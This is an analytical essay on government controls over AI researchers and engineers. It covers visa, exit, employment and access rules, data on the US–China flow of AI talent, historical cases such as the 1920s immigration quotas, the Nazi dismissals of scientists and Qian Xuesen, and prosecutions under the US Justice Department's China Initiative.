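# Controlling AI Researchers and Engineers to Limit AI Capability

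## How governments can restrict AI researchers, and who those researchers are

Building an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system takes specialised chips, large amounts of data and electricity, and a fairly small number of researchers and engineers who know how to combine them. A government that wants to slow a rival's progress in AI, or to protect what its own companies have built, can try to control any of these. Most public debate is about chips, which are easier to control because they are physical goods from a few suppliers. Controls on people are older and take more forms. States have refused visas to foreign scientists, kept their own scientists from leaving, forbidden citizens to work for certain foreign firms, and barred people of particular nationalities from laboratories. The United States and China, which lead the field, both restrict AI researchers today, while companies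 and universities in both countries compete to hire the same people.

### Four points of control

A state can act on a researcher at entry, at exit, in employment, or at the moment of access to technology.

Governments can control who enters the country to study or work by refusing visas, delaying them or charging high fees. According to Rahman, in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on some petitions for the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled foreign workers, after a federal judge blocked an earlier fee of $100,000. Governments can also use entry policy to attract researchers. China has spent the past two years courting them from abroad with a new visa for scientists and generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

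Governments can use exit controls to limit which AI researchers may leave the country. A government can impose an exit ban, which border officers enforce, or require researchers to get travel approval for each trip. China has restricted travel by some AI staff.

Employment controls limit who may work for whom, and they can apply to citizens living abroad. In 2022 the United States restricted its citizens and permanent residents, wherever they lived, from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants.

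Access controls let researchers stay in their country and job but limit what they may see or use there. The main American tool is the deemed export rule. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the release counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. The legal term "foreign person" excludes citizens, permanent residents, and protected refugees and asylees. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to cut foreign persons off from two entire models made by Anthropic, an American AI company.

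Border officers can enforce entry and exit rules because they already check everybody who crosses. Employment and access rules depend much more on companies, since no official reads every job offer or monitors every engineer's work.

### Two aims that people confuse

Supporters of these controls usually want one of two things, though they often talk as if the two were the same. The first is denial, or keeping skilled people from working for the rival at all. The second is preventing leakage, or keeping particular knowledge from reaching the rival through someone who has it.

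The aim of keeping knowledge from a rival can conflict with the aim of drawing away its researchers. If the United States refuses a visa to a gifted Chinese applicant for a doctorate in machine learning, it closes one route by which American know-how might leak, but the applicant remains in China, available to Chinese employers. If it instead admits the applicant and later grants permanent residence, China loses a researcher, but the United States accepts some risk that knowledge will reach China through visits, friendships or an eventual return.

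Zwetsloot, in *China’s Approach to Tech Talent*, found that Chinese officials saw America's ability to attract and keep Chinese talent as a serious impediment to their technological ambitions. If they are right, admitting Chinese talent is one way for the United States to hold back China's technological progress. Zwetsloot also doubted that the United States could do much about leakage by restricting Chinese talent on its own, and gave priority to diplomacy with allies.

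The other points of control differ in whether they serve to limit leaks, deny a rival skilled labour, or both. An exit ban serves both aims, because it keeps people and what they know in the country. An access rule serves only to limit leaks, since an engineer whom an American company locks out of a model may still take a job in Shenzhen. Employment bans mainly deny the rival skilled labour, though they also keep those workers' know-how out of the rival's plants.

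Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, accepts that limiting Chinese access to American universities may weaken China, but argues that sweeping restrictions harm the United States more. American research relies more heavily on foreign students and staff than Chinese research does, Simon argues, and China will work harder on its own if it has less access to American training. These are arguments against broad denial of access, and Simon still supports tighter controls in sensitive areas to prevent leakage through intellectual property theft and illicit technology transfer.

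Leakage covers two different events. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) quotes concerns in a report to the White House science office that foreign staff might pass trade secrets to companies abroad, or might go home with "intangible technology" acquired in the United States. Taking trade secrets is unlawful, but the Academies regard going home with better skills as inherent in international education and collaboration, and as a strength of the system. A government can prevent it only by stopping people from learning or from leaving.

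### What a person carries that a paper does not

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain from experience and that papers and code do not fully record.

Suppose a team is training a model on several thousand chips for several weeks. The engineers watch the loss most closely. It measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and it should drift downwards. In the third week it jumps. A faulty chip may be returning slightly wrong sums, the model may have hit a batch of corrupted text, or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) may be too high for this stage of training. The jump may also be harmless, since some spikes go away by themselves. The engineers have to decide whether to wait or go back to yesterday's saved copy. Waiting wastes compute (processing power, often the team's scarcest resource) if the run is ruined, but going back unnecessarily throws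 away a day's work on thousands of chips.

An engineer who has watched many training runs can often make a good guess from the shape of the curve and a few other measurements. If the company publishes a paper, the paper may mention that the team restarted the run and skipped some data, but it is much less likely to record the settings that the team tried on small models and dropped, or the warning signs that turned out to be harmless.

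People who change employers bring that judgement with them and can apply it to faults that no document anticipated. They can also tell new colleagues what not to try. This may well be the most valuable part of what they bring, because avoiding dead ends saves the compute that failed experiments would have used. A country short of chips probably gains more from it than a country with plenty.

Researchers who leave the United States for China differ in how much unpublished knowledge they take with them. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author on widely cited papers, then returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses him as its example of a high-impact returnee. Much of what Yang took home had already been published.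 Yao Shunyu's move raises more concern about leakage because Yao left OpenAI, where the methods are largely secret, to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent (KrASIA, *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*). A new employer can benefit from what an engineer in that position knows, even if the engineer copies no files.

One person can transfer only so much know-how. It ages quickly in a field that changes every few months, and it loses some of its value away from the team and machines that produced it. People can also build it up at home. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its performance stunned competitors, and none of the core contributors held a degree from outside China, according to The Economist. A Stanford analysis cited by TIME found that more than half of the researchers responsible had never left China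 for school or work. Across the five main papers that DeepSeek had published, about a quarter of the researchers had studied at American institutions, and most of those had returned, according to a Hoover Institution and Stanford report summarised by Fortune. So foreign training helped DeepSeek somewhat, but a strong team could apparently do without most of it. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports that a newer study from the same two institutions concludes that visa curbs or export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap with China.

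### Who the researchers are

How many people such controls would touch depends on who counts as a leading researcher, and the best-known figures rest on different definitions.

About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a common estimate published in July 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Voices of Innovation* combined three lists of 100 people at US institutions: those with the most AI papers from 2010 to 2021, those with the most citations, and those with the highest h-index (a researcher with an h-index of 50 has 50 papers with at least 50 citations each). Removing duplicates left 217 people. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan.

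The figure describes people with long and distinguished careers. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or had retired by 2022, and about 74 percent had worked mainly at universities while publishing. "Foreign-educated" includes anyone who went to high school or earned any degree abroad, and CSET made no claim about immigration status. Many of the 70 percent are presumably citizens or permanent residents by now, so American rules on foreign persons would not apply to them. The figure is good evidence of how much the United States has gained from immigration, but it is much too high as an estimate of how many people a nationality rule would cover today.

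The second well-known source counts younger and more recently active researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, studied people whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a rough proxy for origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) uses "top-tier" to mean roughly the top 20 percent of the field, because the conference accepts about a fifth to a quarter of submissions. A narrower "most elite" group represents the top 2 percent. Two teams have since done similar counts for NeurIPS 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors, and The Economist sampled 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

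| NeurIPS authors | First degree in China | Working in China | Working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 41% | 34% |
| 2025, The Economist | 51% | 37% | 32% |

More of these authors now work in China than in the United States, whereas in 2019 the United States led by more than five to one. The direction of that change is beyond doubt, but differences of a few percentage points are less reliable. Carnegie's new study puts the 2022 shares at 46 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China, while Sheehan and Zhuang, also at Carnegie, had given the 42 and 28 percent in the table for the same conference. Stan (2026) notes in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Carnegie's data come from career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview,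 the site that handles NeurIPS submissions.

A falling American share does not mean fewer researchers in America. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew at anything like the same rate, the count of those working in the United States rose by more than half. (It also follows that "top-tier" is a looser label than it was in 2019, when the conference took 1,428 papers.)

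The United States still depends heavily on Chinese-trained people. The Economist found that roughly 35 percent of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, about the same share as had one from the United States. Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States stay, but a smaller share now come. Among authors with a first degree from China, the share working in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025, by Carnegie's count.

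Carnegie reports a balance of 30 to 1 in the flow of talent between the United States and China, down from 46 to 1. The ratio compares people of Chinese origin working in America with people of American origin working in China. It is easy to misread because it leaves out Chinese researchers who trained in the United States and went home, the people a government worried about leakage would most want to count. The Economist comes closer to measuring this group, reporting that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent had returned by 2019 and 28 percent by 2025.

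Conference papers also miss much of the work that matters most for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Leading American researchers increasingly work in labs that publish little, as The Economist points out, while Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion. NeurIPS counts therefore probably overstate China's strength. Staff lists are another source, though an incomplete one. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Half of the first researchers in Meta's "superintelligence" lab were from China, according to a leaked list.

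Those lists also show how concentrated frontier AI work is, with hundreds of people building a given model, compared with tens of thousands of conference authors. In the older CSET group, 62 percent had worked at ten institutions, and Google and Microsoft alone employed about a quarter. Official data cited by Rahman show that Anthropic had 219 approved H-1B workers over fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Just Security distinguishes the many employees at a company who need only basic screening from the few who could move a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it.

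To deny China skilled people, a government would therefore have to influence the careers of thousands of researchers, most of whom already live in China. Stopping leakage from a frontier lab involves only a few hundred people at a handful of known locations.

### Five questions for every measure

Measures as different as a visa fee and an exit ban are hard to compare without asking the same questions about each. Five questions cover most of the differences.

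- Who is covered? A rule may pick people out by nationality, by residence, by employer or by the task they perform, and small changes of wording can add or remove thousands.
- Who decides? It may be a legislature, a ministry acting by letter, a border officer or a company's own security staff, and the person affected may or may not have a way to appeal.
- How is the measure meant to work? The answer should name denial or leakage, and describe the steps by which the restriction leads to a less capable rival or a better-kept secret.
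- What did it do? This is usually the hardest to establish. Carnegie attributes the rise in Chinese researchers staying at home both to tighter American visa rules and to a booming job market in China, and its data cannot separate the two.
- What did it cost? The people restricted pay first, in lost jobs, separated families or years of suspicion. The state that imposes the rule may pay as well, if the researchers it needs decide to work somewhere else.

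## What happened when countries shut out or lost scientists: three historical cases

Measuring how a restriction affected a country's research requires estimating what would have happened without it. Economists can do this reasonably well for two cases from the last century, the American immigration quotas of the 1920s and Nazi Germany's dismissal of Jewish and dissident scientists. Both affected some fields or university departments much more than others, for reasons that had little to do with their scientific promise, so the less affected ones can serve as a comparison group. The third case, the American treatment of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, is more dramatic, but it concerns one man and offers no such comparison.

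### The American quotas of the 1920s

In 1921 Congress capped yearly immigration from each country at 3 percent of the number of people from that country counted in the 1910 U.S. census. The cap had little effect on eastern and southern Europeans, because so many had already arrived by 1910. In 1924 Congress lowered it to 2 percent and switched to the 1890 census, taken before most of them had arrived. Immigration from Italy fell by more than 90 percent, while immigration from Britain and Ireland fell by only 19 percent. The quota system lasted until 1965. Congress wanted to keep out unskilled workers, so it exempted students and professors with at least two years in the job.

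Many scientists stopped coming anyway. Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, reconstructed the careers of 82,094 scientists from a 1956 directory. Scientists from eastern and southern Europe arrived in numbers comparable to those from northern and western Europe until 1924, but fell far behind afterward. If the earlier ratio had held, American science would have had 1,164 more eastern and southern European scientists by 1956. (An earlier version of the study, Moser and San (2019), *Immigration, Science and Invention*, estimated 1,170.) By separate estimates, the country lost 670 people who would have come as students and 122 as professors, although the law exempted both groups.

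These counts are less reliable than they look because many German scientists, who presumably count as northern and western Europeans, came as refugees after 1933. Their arrival would have shifted the ratio even without quotas. But Eastern European Jews had at least as much reason to flee, so the error may not be large.

To measure the effect on invention, Moser and colleagues used keywords to sort the authors of about six million publications into 1,500 research fields. The American scientists in the physical sciences worked in 646 of these. In 332 of the 646, researchers based in eastern or southern Europe had been active before the quotas, and the other 314 fields serve as the comparison. The main regression is

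$$\ln(\text{patents}_{jt} + 0.01) = \beta \cdot ESE_j \cdot post_t + \gamma_j + \delta_t + \epsilon_{jt}$$

where $j$ is a field and $t$ a year, $ESE_j$ equals 1 for the exposed fields, and $post_t$ equals 1 after 1924. The term $\gamma_j$ absorbs lasting differences between fields and $\delta_t$ absorbs whatever affected all fields in a given year, so $\beta$ captures the extra change in exposed fields after the quotas. The estimate is −0.346. Since $e^{-0.346}$ is about 0.71, American scientists produced about 29 percent fewer patents in exposed fields than the comparison fields would have predicted. In the fields where most of the researchers had worked in eastern or southern Europe, the shortfall was 51 percent. (In their conclusion Moser and colleagues write of roughly two thirds fewer innovations, which does not match their own regressions.)

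Moser and colleagues estimate that the 568 missing physical scientists would themselves have produced 1,331 patents by 1950, only about 6 percent of the total shortfall of 21,674 patents. Most of the rest comes from American-born scientists who patented less. Even scientists already established in the United States, who might have gained from weaker competition, patented about 10 percent less if they worked in exposed fields.

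Moser and colleagues attribute this mainly to lost collaboration. They cite the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, whom the United States denied a re-entry visa in 1954 and kept out until 1963. The American share of his new co-authors fell from 60 percent before the denial to 24 percent during those years. Beyond this one case, they found that the American co-inventors of eastern and southern European scientists, and those co-inventors' own co-inventors, patented about a quarter less than expected.

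I am cautious about how much of the shortfall to attribute to collaboration. The shortfall of 21,674 patents works out to about 38 for each of the 568 missing scientists, of which only two or three would have been the scientist's own. Each scientist would have had to inspire about 36 patents by other people. An exceptional collaborator like Erdős might do that, but it is a lot to expect of the average immigrant physicist. The shortfall would also include the effects of anything else that held back the exposed fields after 1924.

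Comparison with Canada, which imposed no such quotas, is evidence against the explanation that these fields were running out of ideas and would have slowed down anyway. Canadian scientists' patenting in the same fields showed no comparable fall, and the American shortfall measured against Canada is 32 percent. Labour supply is harder to rule out as an explanation. The quotas also cut the number of ordinary workers, and Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) found that the growing scarcity of labour discouraged invention, partly because invention and large-scale labour went together. If the exposed fields served industries that relied heavily on immigrant workers, the loss of those workers explains some of the 29 percent. The Canadian comparison cannot settle this, because Canada did not shut those workers out either.

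The shortfall is also relative to growth in other fields. American scientists in the data filed 165 successful patent applications a year in exposed fields before the quotas and 847 a year afterwards, while the number in the comparison fields rose from 188 to 1,784. Some American scientists may have chosen other fields, in which case the country lost less than the field comparison implies.

Some of the scientists the United States lost worked elsewhere. In 1925, the year after the stricter law passed, 15 scientists from eastern and southern Europe moved to Palestine, where such immigrants helped build the universities of the future Israel. Moser and colleagues found only one Jewish scientist from those parts of Europe who moved to the United States that year.

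### Dismissed professors and bombed buildings

On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", along with political opponents. The order covered university staff, and more than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. By 1941, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers (17 percent). Within a few years Allied bombing had destroyed many buildings at the same universities.

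Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these two disasters to compare how much scientists and physical capital contribute to research output. This is very hard in normal times, because strong departments attract both good scientists and good laboratories. But scientists were dismissed for their ancestry or politics, and the bombs fell for military reasons, so neither loss should have depended on how promising a department's research was. Waldinger could therefore estimate how much more output fell in departments that lost more scientists, and in those that lost more of their buildings.

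When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output typically varies) in the short run and stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much, and the effect faded.

Waldinger's related work helps explain why the effects of losing scientists lasted. Departments that lost good scientists later hired weaker ones, and their doctoral students did worse. The colleagues who stayed did not become measurably less productive. This is in tension with the American quota study, in which most of the damage came from the effect on colleagues. The results could both hold, since Waldinger looked at people in the same department and Moser, Parsa and San looked at whole fields, but the disagreement is another reason to doubt the largest estimates of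 lost collaboration.

It is easy to read too much into the comparison between people and buildings, because it sets a 10 percent loss of one against a 10 percent loss of the other and does not measure how hard it is to take either away from a rival. How long a loss lasts also depends on how easily it can be replaced. After the war, universities could rebuild with money and ordinary materials, but money alone could not replace a leading physicist who had settled in Princeton. If an outside power had been able to stop the rebuilding, the physical losses might have lasted too.

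Scientists' output also depends on their equipment. The Max Planck Institute's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, which found that scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and persistent drop in output. Modern research relies on such equipment far more than research in most German departments did in the 1930s.

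The main threat to the German result is that other things may have changed along with the dismissals. If Nazi officials interfered more in later appointments at the departments they had purged, that interference would partly explain the weak hiring. Waldinger also compared departments with one another, so if good students avoided a damaged department and enrolled at a healthier one, the local loss would be larger than the national one.

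### American chemistry after the émigrés arrived

The United States benefited from some of the scientists Germany lost. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, focused on chemistry, where patents are a good record of invention. They compared 60 classes of technology in which émigré chemists held American patents with 106 classes in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patents by American inventors nearly doubled in the émigrés' classes, from 149 to 287 per class each year. In the other classes, they rose from 218 to 249. After adjusting for factors such as the age of each technology, and excluding the émigrés' own patents, Moser and colleagues estimated the gain in the émigrés' classes at 31 percent.

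The émigrés may have gone into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore looked at the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when those chemists had no reason to choose their research with American prospects in mind. Using these earlier fields to predict where émigrés would later work raises the estimated gain to 71 percent. One possible reason is that antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising areas, so the simple comparison understated their effect. But when each class is allowed its own earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates lose statistical significance, and Moser and colleagues accept that their baseline estimate may be too high, so the size of the gain remains uncertain despite good evidence that there was one.

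Most of the gain came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields. American inventors already working in those fields did not become more productive, but many others entered, and most of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Moser and colleagues contrast this with a 2012 study by Borjas and Doran, which found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived, possibly because both groups competed for a fixed number of journal pages and other resources. An influx of talent seems to help most when a field has room to expand.

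Only 26 of the dismissed chemists became professionally active in the United States, and 13 of those held American patents. Another 26 went to Britain. The data omit the émigrés' most consequential work, because physicists such as Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller worked on the atomic bomb in secret and rarely patented anything.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States as a student in 1935. According to *China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014), he studied at MIT and Caltech, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and advised the Army Air Forces with the temporary rank of colonel, a job that included questioning the German rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having been a communist, and he lost his security clearance. He decided to return to China, but the US government refused to let him leave. According to Qi's *Qian Xuesen*,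 he was detained for more than ten days at Terminal Island, near Los Angeles. For the next five years he lived effectively under house arrest, though he could still teach at Caltech, according to the Linda Hall Library.

The United States kept roughly 175 Chinese scientists and students from leaving in this period, according to the Wilson Center. In June 1954, a U.S. State Department telegram reported that the Defense Department, after an informal review, had so far found only one, Qian, whom it could not permit to go. The government revoked his restraining order on 3 August 1955, according to the State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva*, and he sailed in September. The Linda Hall Library describes his release as an exchange for 11 American prisoners, but American diplomats maintained at the time that departures depended only on each person's own wishes.

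The five-year wait somewhat reduced leakage, because Qian had lost access to secret work in 1950 and whatever classified knowledge he took home was at least five years old. But it completely failed to deny China a skilled engineer, and it probably removed any wish he had to stay. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, called forcing him out "the stupidest thing this country ever did", according to the Nuclear Museum.

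In China Qian mattered mostly as an organiser. In February 1956, four months after his return, he sent the leadership a proposal for an aviation and missile industry, and that October he became director of the new missile research academy. He trained staff, won money from Mao Zedong and Premier Zhou Enlai, and helped persuade them to put missiles ahead of aircraft. In 1962 he promoted PERT, a scheduling method that the US Navy had used for its Polaris missile in the late 1950s. Qian had left America by then and could not have brought PERT with him, but he had enough experience to recognise which American methods were worth copying.

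He also had a lot of help. Erickson counts about a hundred other Western-trained specialists who returned around the same time. The Soviet Union supplied missiles, blueprints and about a hundred experts. China's first missile was a copy of a Soviet one and flew in November 1960. By 1961 the country's missile factories employed more than 15,000 people. The first missile that Chinese engineers had substantially redesigned failed in 1962 and flew successfully in 1964. Throughout, China's leaders gave the programme priority for staff and materials, even during a famine.

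Retellings tend to exaggerate Qian's role. Aftergood (2008) found a Defense Intelligence Agency briefing that accused him of taking technology from the Titan missile programme to China, although the first Titan development contract dates from October 1955, after he had left. The Los Angeles Times' *Qian Xuesen dies at 98; rocket scientist helped establish Jet Propulsion Laboratory* includes China's first human spaceflight, in 2003, among the feats credited to him, though he was 91 that year. Kulacki and Lewis (2009) warn in *A Place for One's Mat* that Chinese histories of the country's space programme are incomplete because political authorities vet them. Erickson relies on official histories for much of the detail.

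One exceptional case can show that such a loss is possible, but not how often it happens or how large it usually is. Qian is famous because the programme he joined succeeded, and few people write about the others whom the United States held and then released. No one can observe how China's missile programme would have gone without him. Given the Soviet help and the programme's political priority, China would very likely have built ballistic missiles anyway, perhaps some years later. The 1954 telegram is the most useful evidence here because it shows that officials had identified the right man before he left, though this did not give them a way to keep him.

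### How far these cases apply to AI

In all three cases, the evidence of harm is about the country that excluded or drove out its own scientists. None of the cases provides a measure of how a rival is affected when a government refuses to train the rival's students. The German case comes closest to supporting such a policy, but Germany's rival gained by admitting people, the opposite of a visa ban.

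Frontier AI, like 1930s science, depends on a small elite. A few hundred people build each leading model, so losing several dozen of them would be proportionally similar to the German chemistry dismissals. Waldinger's finding about hiring probably also applies, because good researchers still choose employers partly for the colleagues they will have.

The speed of AI development makes the historical estimates harder to use. American patenting in the exposed fields fell clearly behind only around 1930, six years after the 1924 law, and the gain from the émigré chemists peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s. ChatGPT has been out for less than six years. Know-how may well spread faster in AI, where a project takes months, but effects that took decades to unfold provide little evidence that a government could slow a rival within two or three years.

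The chemists often patented alone or with a few others, while AI teams can number in the hundreds, and a team that size can usually cover for one departure. Qian's case is closer to AI, because his programme employed thousands and needed somebody to decide what they should work on. If one person can still matter a great deal in AI, it is probably someone in that position.

Controls on people are less effective when methods are published, but they can still have some effect. Journals kept crossing the Atlantic after 1924, yet American scientists in the exposed fields apparently still suffered from the lack of contact. But an AI paper published with code and model weights conveys much more than a chemistry article did then. The unpublished knowledge of leading American companies is closer to the kind that spreads through personal contact.

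The analogy is weakest for compute. A cluster of advanced chips is more like the specialised equipment in the laboratory-disaster study than a bombed lecture hall, especially if export controls stop the owner from replacing it. A fixed supply of chips also affects how much each additional researcher contributes. Researchers in a lab short of compute compete for time on the same machines, much as the mathematicians competed for journal pages, so another competent engineer may add little unless they have the experience to help the others avoid failed experiments.

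## The China Initiative: prosecuting researchers, 2018 to 2022, and what followed

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme that used criminal law to stop American technology from reaching China. Unlike visa rules and exit bans, which restrict people who may never have done anything wrong, criminal law is supposed to restrict only people whose wrongdoing a prosecutor has proved in court. Some of the programme's cases were about theft, but many of the best-known ones were about professors who had not told their universities or funders about work in China that was usually legal in itself.

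### Two kinds of charge

The initiative set priorities for federal prosecutors and the FBI in enforcing existing laws, and created no new crimes. According to a Department of Justice fact sheet, Assistant Attorney General John Demers led it with a senior FBI executive and five US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in their districts. Several of its ten goals, such as reviewing foreign investment, had little to do with scientists. The first goal was to pursue theft of trade secrets. The second was to deal with "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in universities, laboratories and defence companies whom China was supposedly drawing into passing on technology.

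The Department of Justice's *The China Initiative* (2020), a review of the initiative's first two years, explains the thinking behind the second goal. Chinese talent programmes offer foreign-based scientists money, titles and laboratories. In return, recruits generally promise to recruit others, publish in the Chinese institution's name and let it claim intellectual property. Joining is legal, as a department official conceded, and the research might not be secret. But if a scientist hides the arrangement, the university cannot check for conflicts of interest, and the department thought this gave China a way to exploit research funded by American taxpayers.

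Prosecutors could therefore bring two very different kinds of cases. In a theft case, they have to prove that someone took a trade secret, which is information whose value depends on its owner keeping it secret. If the thief also intended to benefit a foreign government, the crime is economic espionage.

In a disclosure case, prosecutors do not have to show that the researcher passed on any secrets. To prove a false statement, they must show that the researcher knowingly and wilfully said something untrue in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, and that the statement was material, meaning that it could have influenced a decision by the agency. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Prosecutors argued that a scientist who hid a Chinese job had obtained a research grant by deception, which is why these cases are commonly called "grant fraud".

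Disclosure cases were hard to win, although they look easier to bring because the evidence is often a form with a space left blank. Prosecutors still had to prove what the researcher intended and why the omission mattered.

### Counting the cases

The initiative was a label the department attached to cases, so the totals depend on who counted them. The best-known independent count is a database that MIT Technology Review published in December 2021. It contained 77 cases with at least 150 defendants, and about 75 percent of the cases had not led to a conviction, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025). The magazine counted nearly 90 percent of the defendants as being of Chinese heritage.

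The 75 percent includes cases that were still awaiting trial and others in which the defendants were out of reach in China, so it is not a failure rate.

The Justice Department's own figures cover less. In its November 2020 review, it counted five economic espionage cases since the initiative's launch and more than ten trade-secret theft cases with some link to China. Three defendants in the theft cases had pleaded guilty over the previous year. In the same year, the department had charged ten academics, mostly with fraud, false statements, tax offences or smuggling, and convicted three.

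Emails that the Department of Justice later released show that its press office compiled the public list of cases from press releases, with guidance from the National Security Division. In November 2021 a journalist from MIT Technology Review pointed out that only 17 of the 75 cases on the list were for economic espionage. (The department's figure of five was a year older, and the journalist may also have been counting ordinary trade-secret theft, which falls under the same law, the Economic Espionage Act.) A former spokesman replied that the initiative had never been limited to economic espionage. The journalist had also asked why the list included a man who financed turtle trafficking, a case that had nothing to do with China.

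Later that month the press office removed the turtle case from the list. It also removed cases that had ended in dismissal or acquittal, though their original press releases stayed online with a note about the outcome. A conviction rate calculated from the revised list would therefore exclude those dismissals and acquittals.

The high share of Chinese defendants predates the initiative. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study of cases under the Economic Espionage Act, used defendants' names to estimate their ancestry. People of Chinese descent made up 17 percent of those charged from 1997 to 2009 and 52 percent afterwards. Whether China-linked theft had increased or investigators had started looking harder for it cannot be determined from names, though probably both happened.

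### Four professors

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), at home in front of his wife and daughter in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese posts and awards from the Department of Energy when he applied for a grant. They dropped the case a year later. An Energy Department official had told them that Chen had no duty to disclose the posts at the time, and that the department would probably have funded him anyway, according to Fox Business' *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties*. Prosecutors could therefore no longer show that the omissions were material. In the Department of Justice's *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal* (2022), Rollins said that her office could no longer meet its burden of proof. Chen went back to work, but he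 changed his line of research and stopped applying for federal money, telling The Daily Northwestern, "I have decided that's not worth the risk."

In 2018, the FBI began investigating Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee, for espionage, but found none. The agents then turned to his part-time job at Beijing University of Technology and to a law that bars NASA from funding collaboration with China. Prosecutors charged him with defrauding NASA. The jury could not reach a verdict, and Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him in September 2021.

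Thomas (2021), in *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*, sets out Judge Varlan's reasons for acquitting Hu. Hu had told his NASA contacts about his Chinese collaborators, and those contacts and university staff had deleted references to the collaborators from his application. The university's form gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what to report, while Hu's Chinese contracts required as little as two months' work a year at about $4,700 a month. Varlan also found no fraud, because NASA had received the research it paid for. By the time of the acquittal, the university had fired Hu, a Canadian who could not renew his permission to work while under indictment. He returned to his post in early 2022.

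Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, is a more awkward case for critics of the initiative, because he does seem to have hidden something substantial. According to the Tenth Circuit's ruling in *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024), a visiting scholar angry about credit for a paper demanded $300,000 from Tao, then reported him to the FBI as a spy when he ignored her. The FBI found no espionage, but it learned that Fuzhou University had offered him a full-time professorship. Tao had asked a Kansas colleague about splitting his time with a university in Germany. He recruited students for a laboratory in Fuzhou, drafted Chinese grant applications and left the disclosure section of his annual Kansas form blank. He spent most of his time in China from December 2018 until his arrest in August 2019. Prosecutors had no direct evidence that he ever entered into a contract with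 Fuzhou University.

Prosecutors charged Tao with ten crimes, but no conviction stood. They dropped two counts before trial, the jury acquitted him on four, and the trial judge threw out three of the four convictions. In July 2024 the appeal court reversed the last one, for a false statement on a University of Kansas form. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that the statement was false, but found that it could not have influenced any pending funding decision. Tao signed the form in September 2018, after both of his federal funders had approved his grants, and the university never applied for more on his behalf. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that it was enough for the form to contain the kind of information that agencies would want when awarding grants. Many more disclosure cases would have succeeded under that standard.

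Charles Lieber, who had chaired Harvard's chemistry department, is not of Chinese descent. Prosecutors accused him of lying to federal investigators about his part in the Thousand Talents Program, China's best-known recruitment scheme, and of hiding income he received from Wuhan University of Technology. In December 2021 a jury convicted him on all six counts, four of which concerned taxes and foreign bank accounts. The judge sentenced him in 2023 to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a fine. In 2025 Lieber, who pioneered electronics small enough to connect with brain cells, became a chair professor at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

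Prosecutors did not show in any of the four cases that secret technology had reached China. The only scientist whose conviction lasted, a leading American researcher, went on to work in China full-time, much as Qian Xuesen did in 1955 after American authorities pursued him. Prosecutors had more success in other disclosure cases. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatology professor in Ohio, pleaded guilty to making false statements as part of a research fraud scheme. A judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison and ordered him to repay more than $3.4 million to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research.

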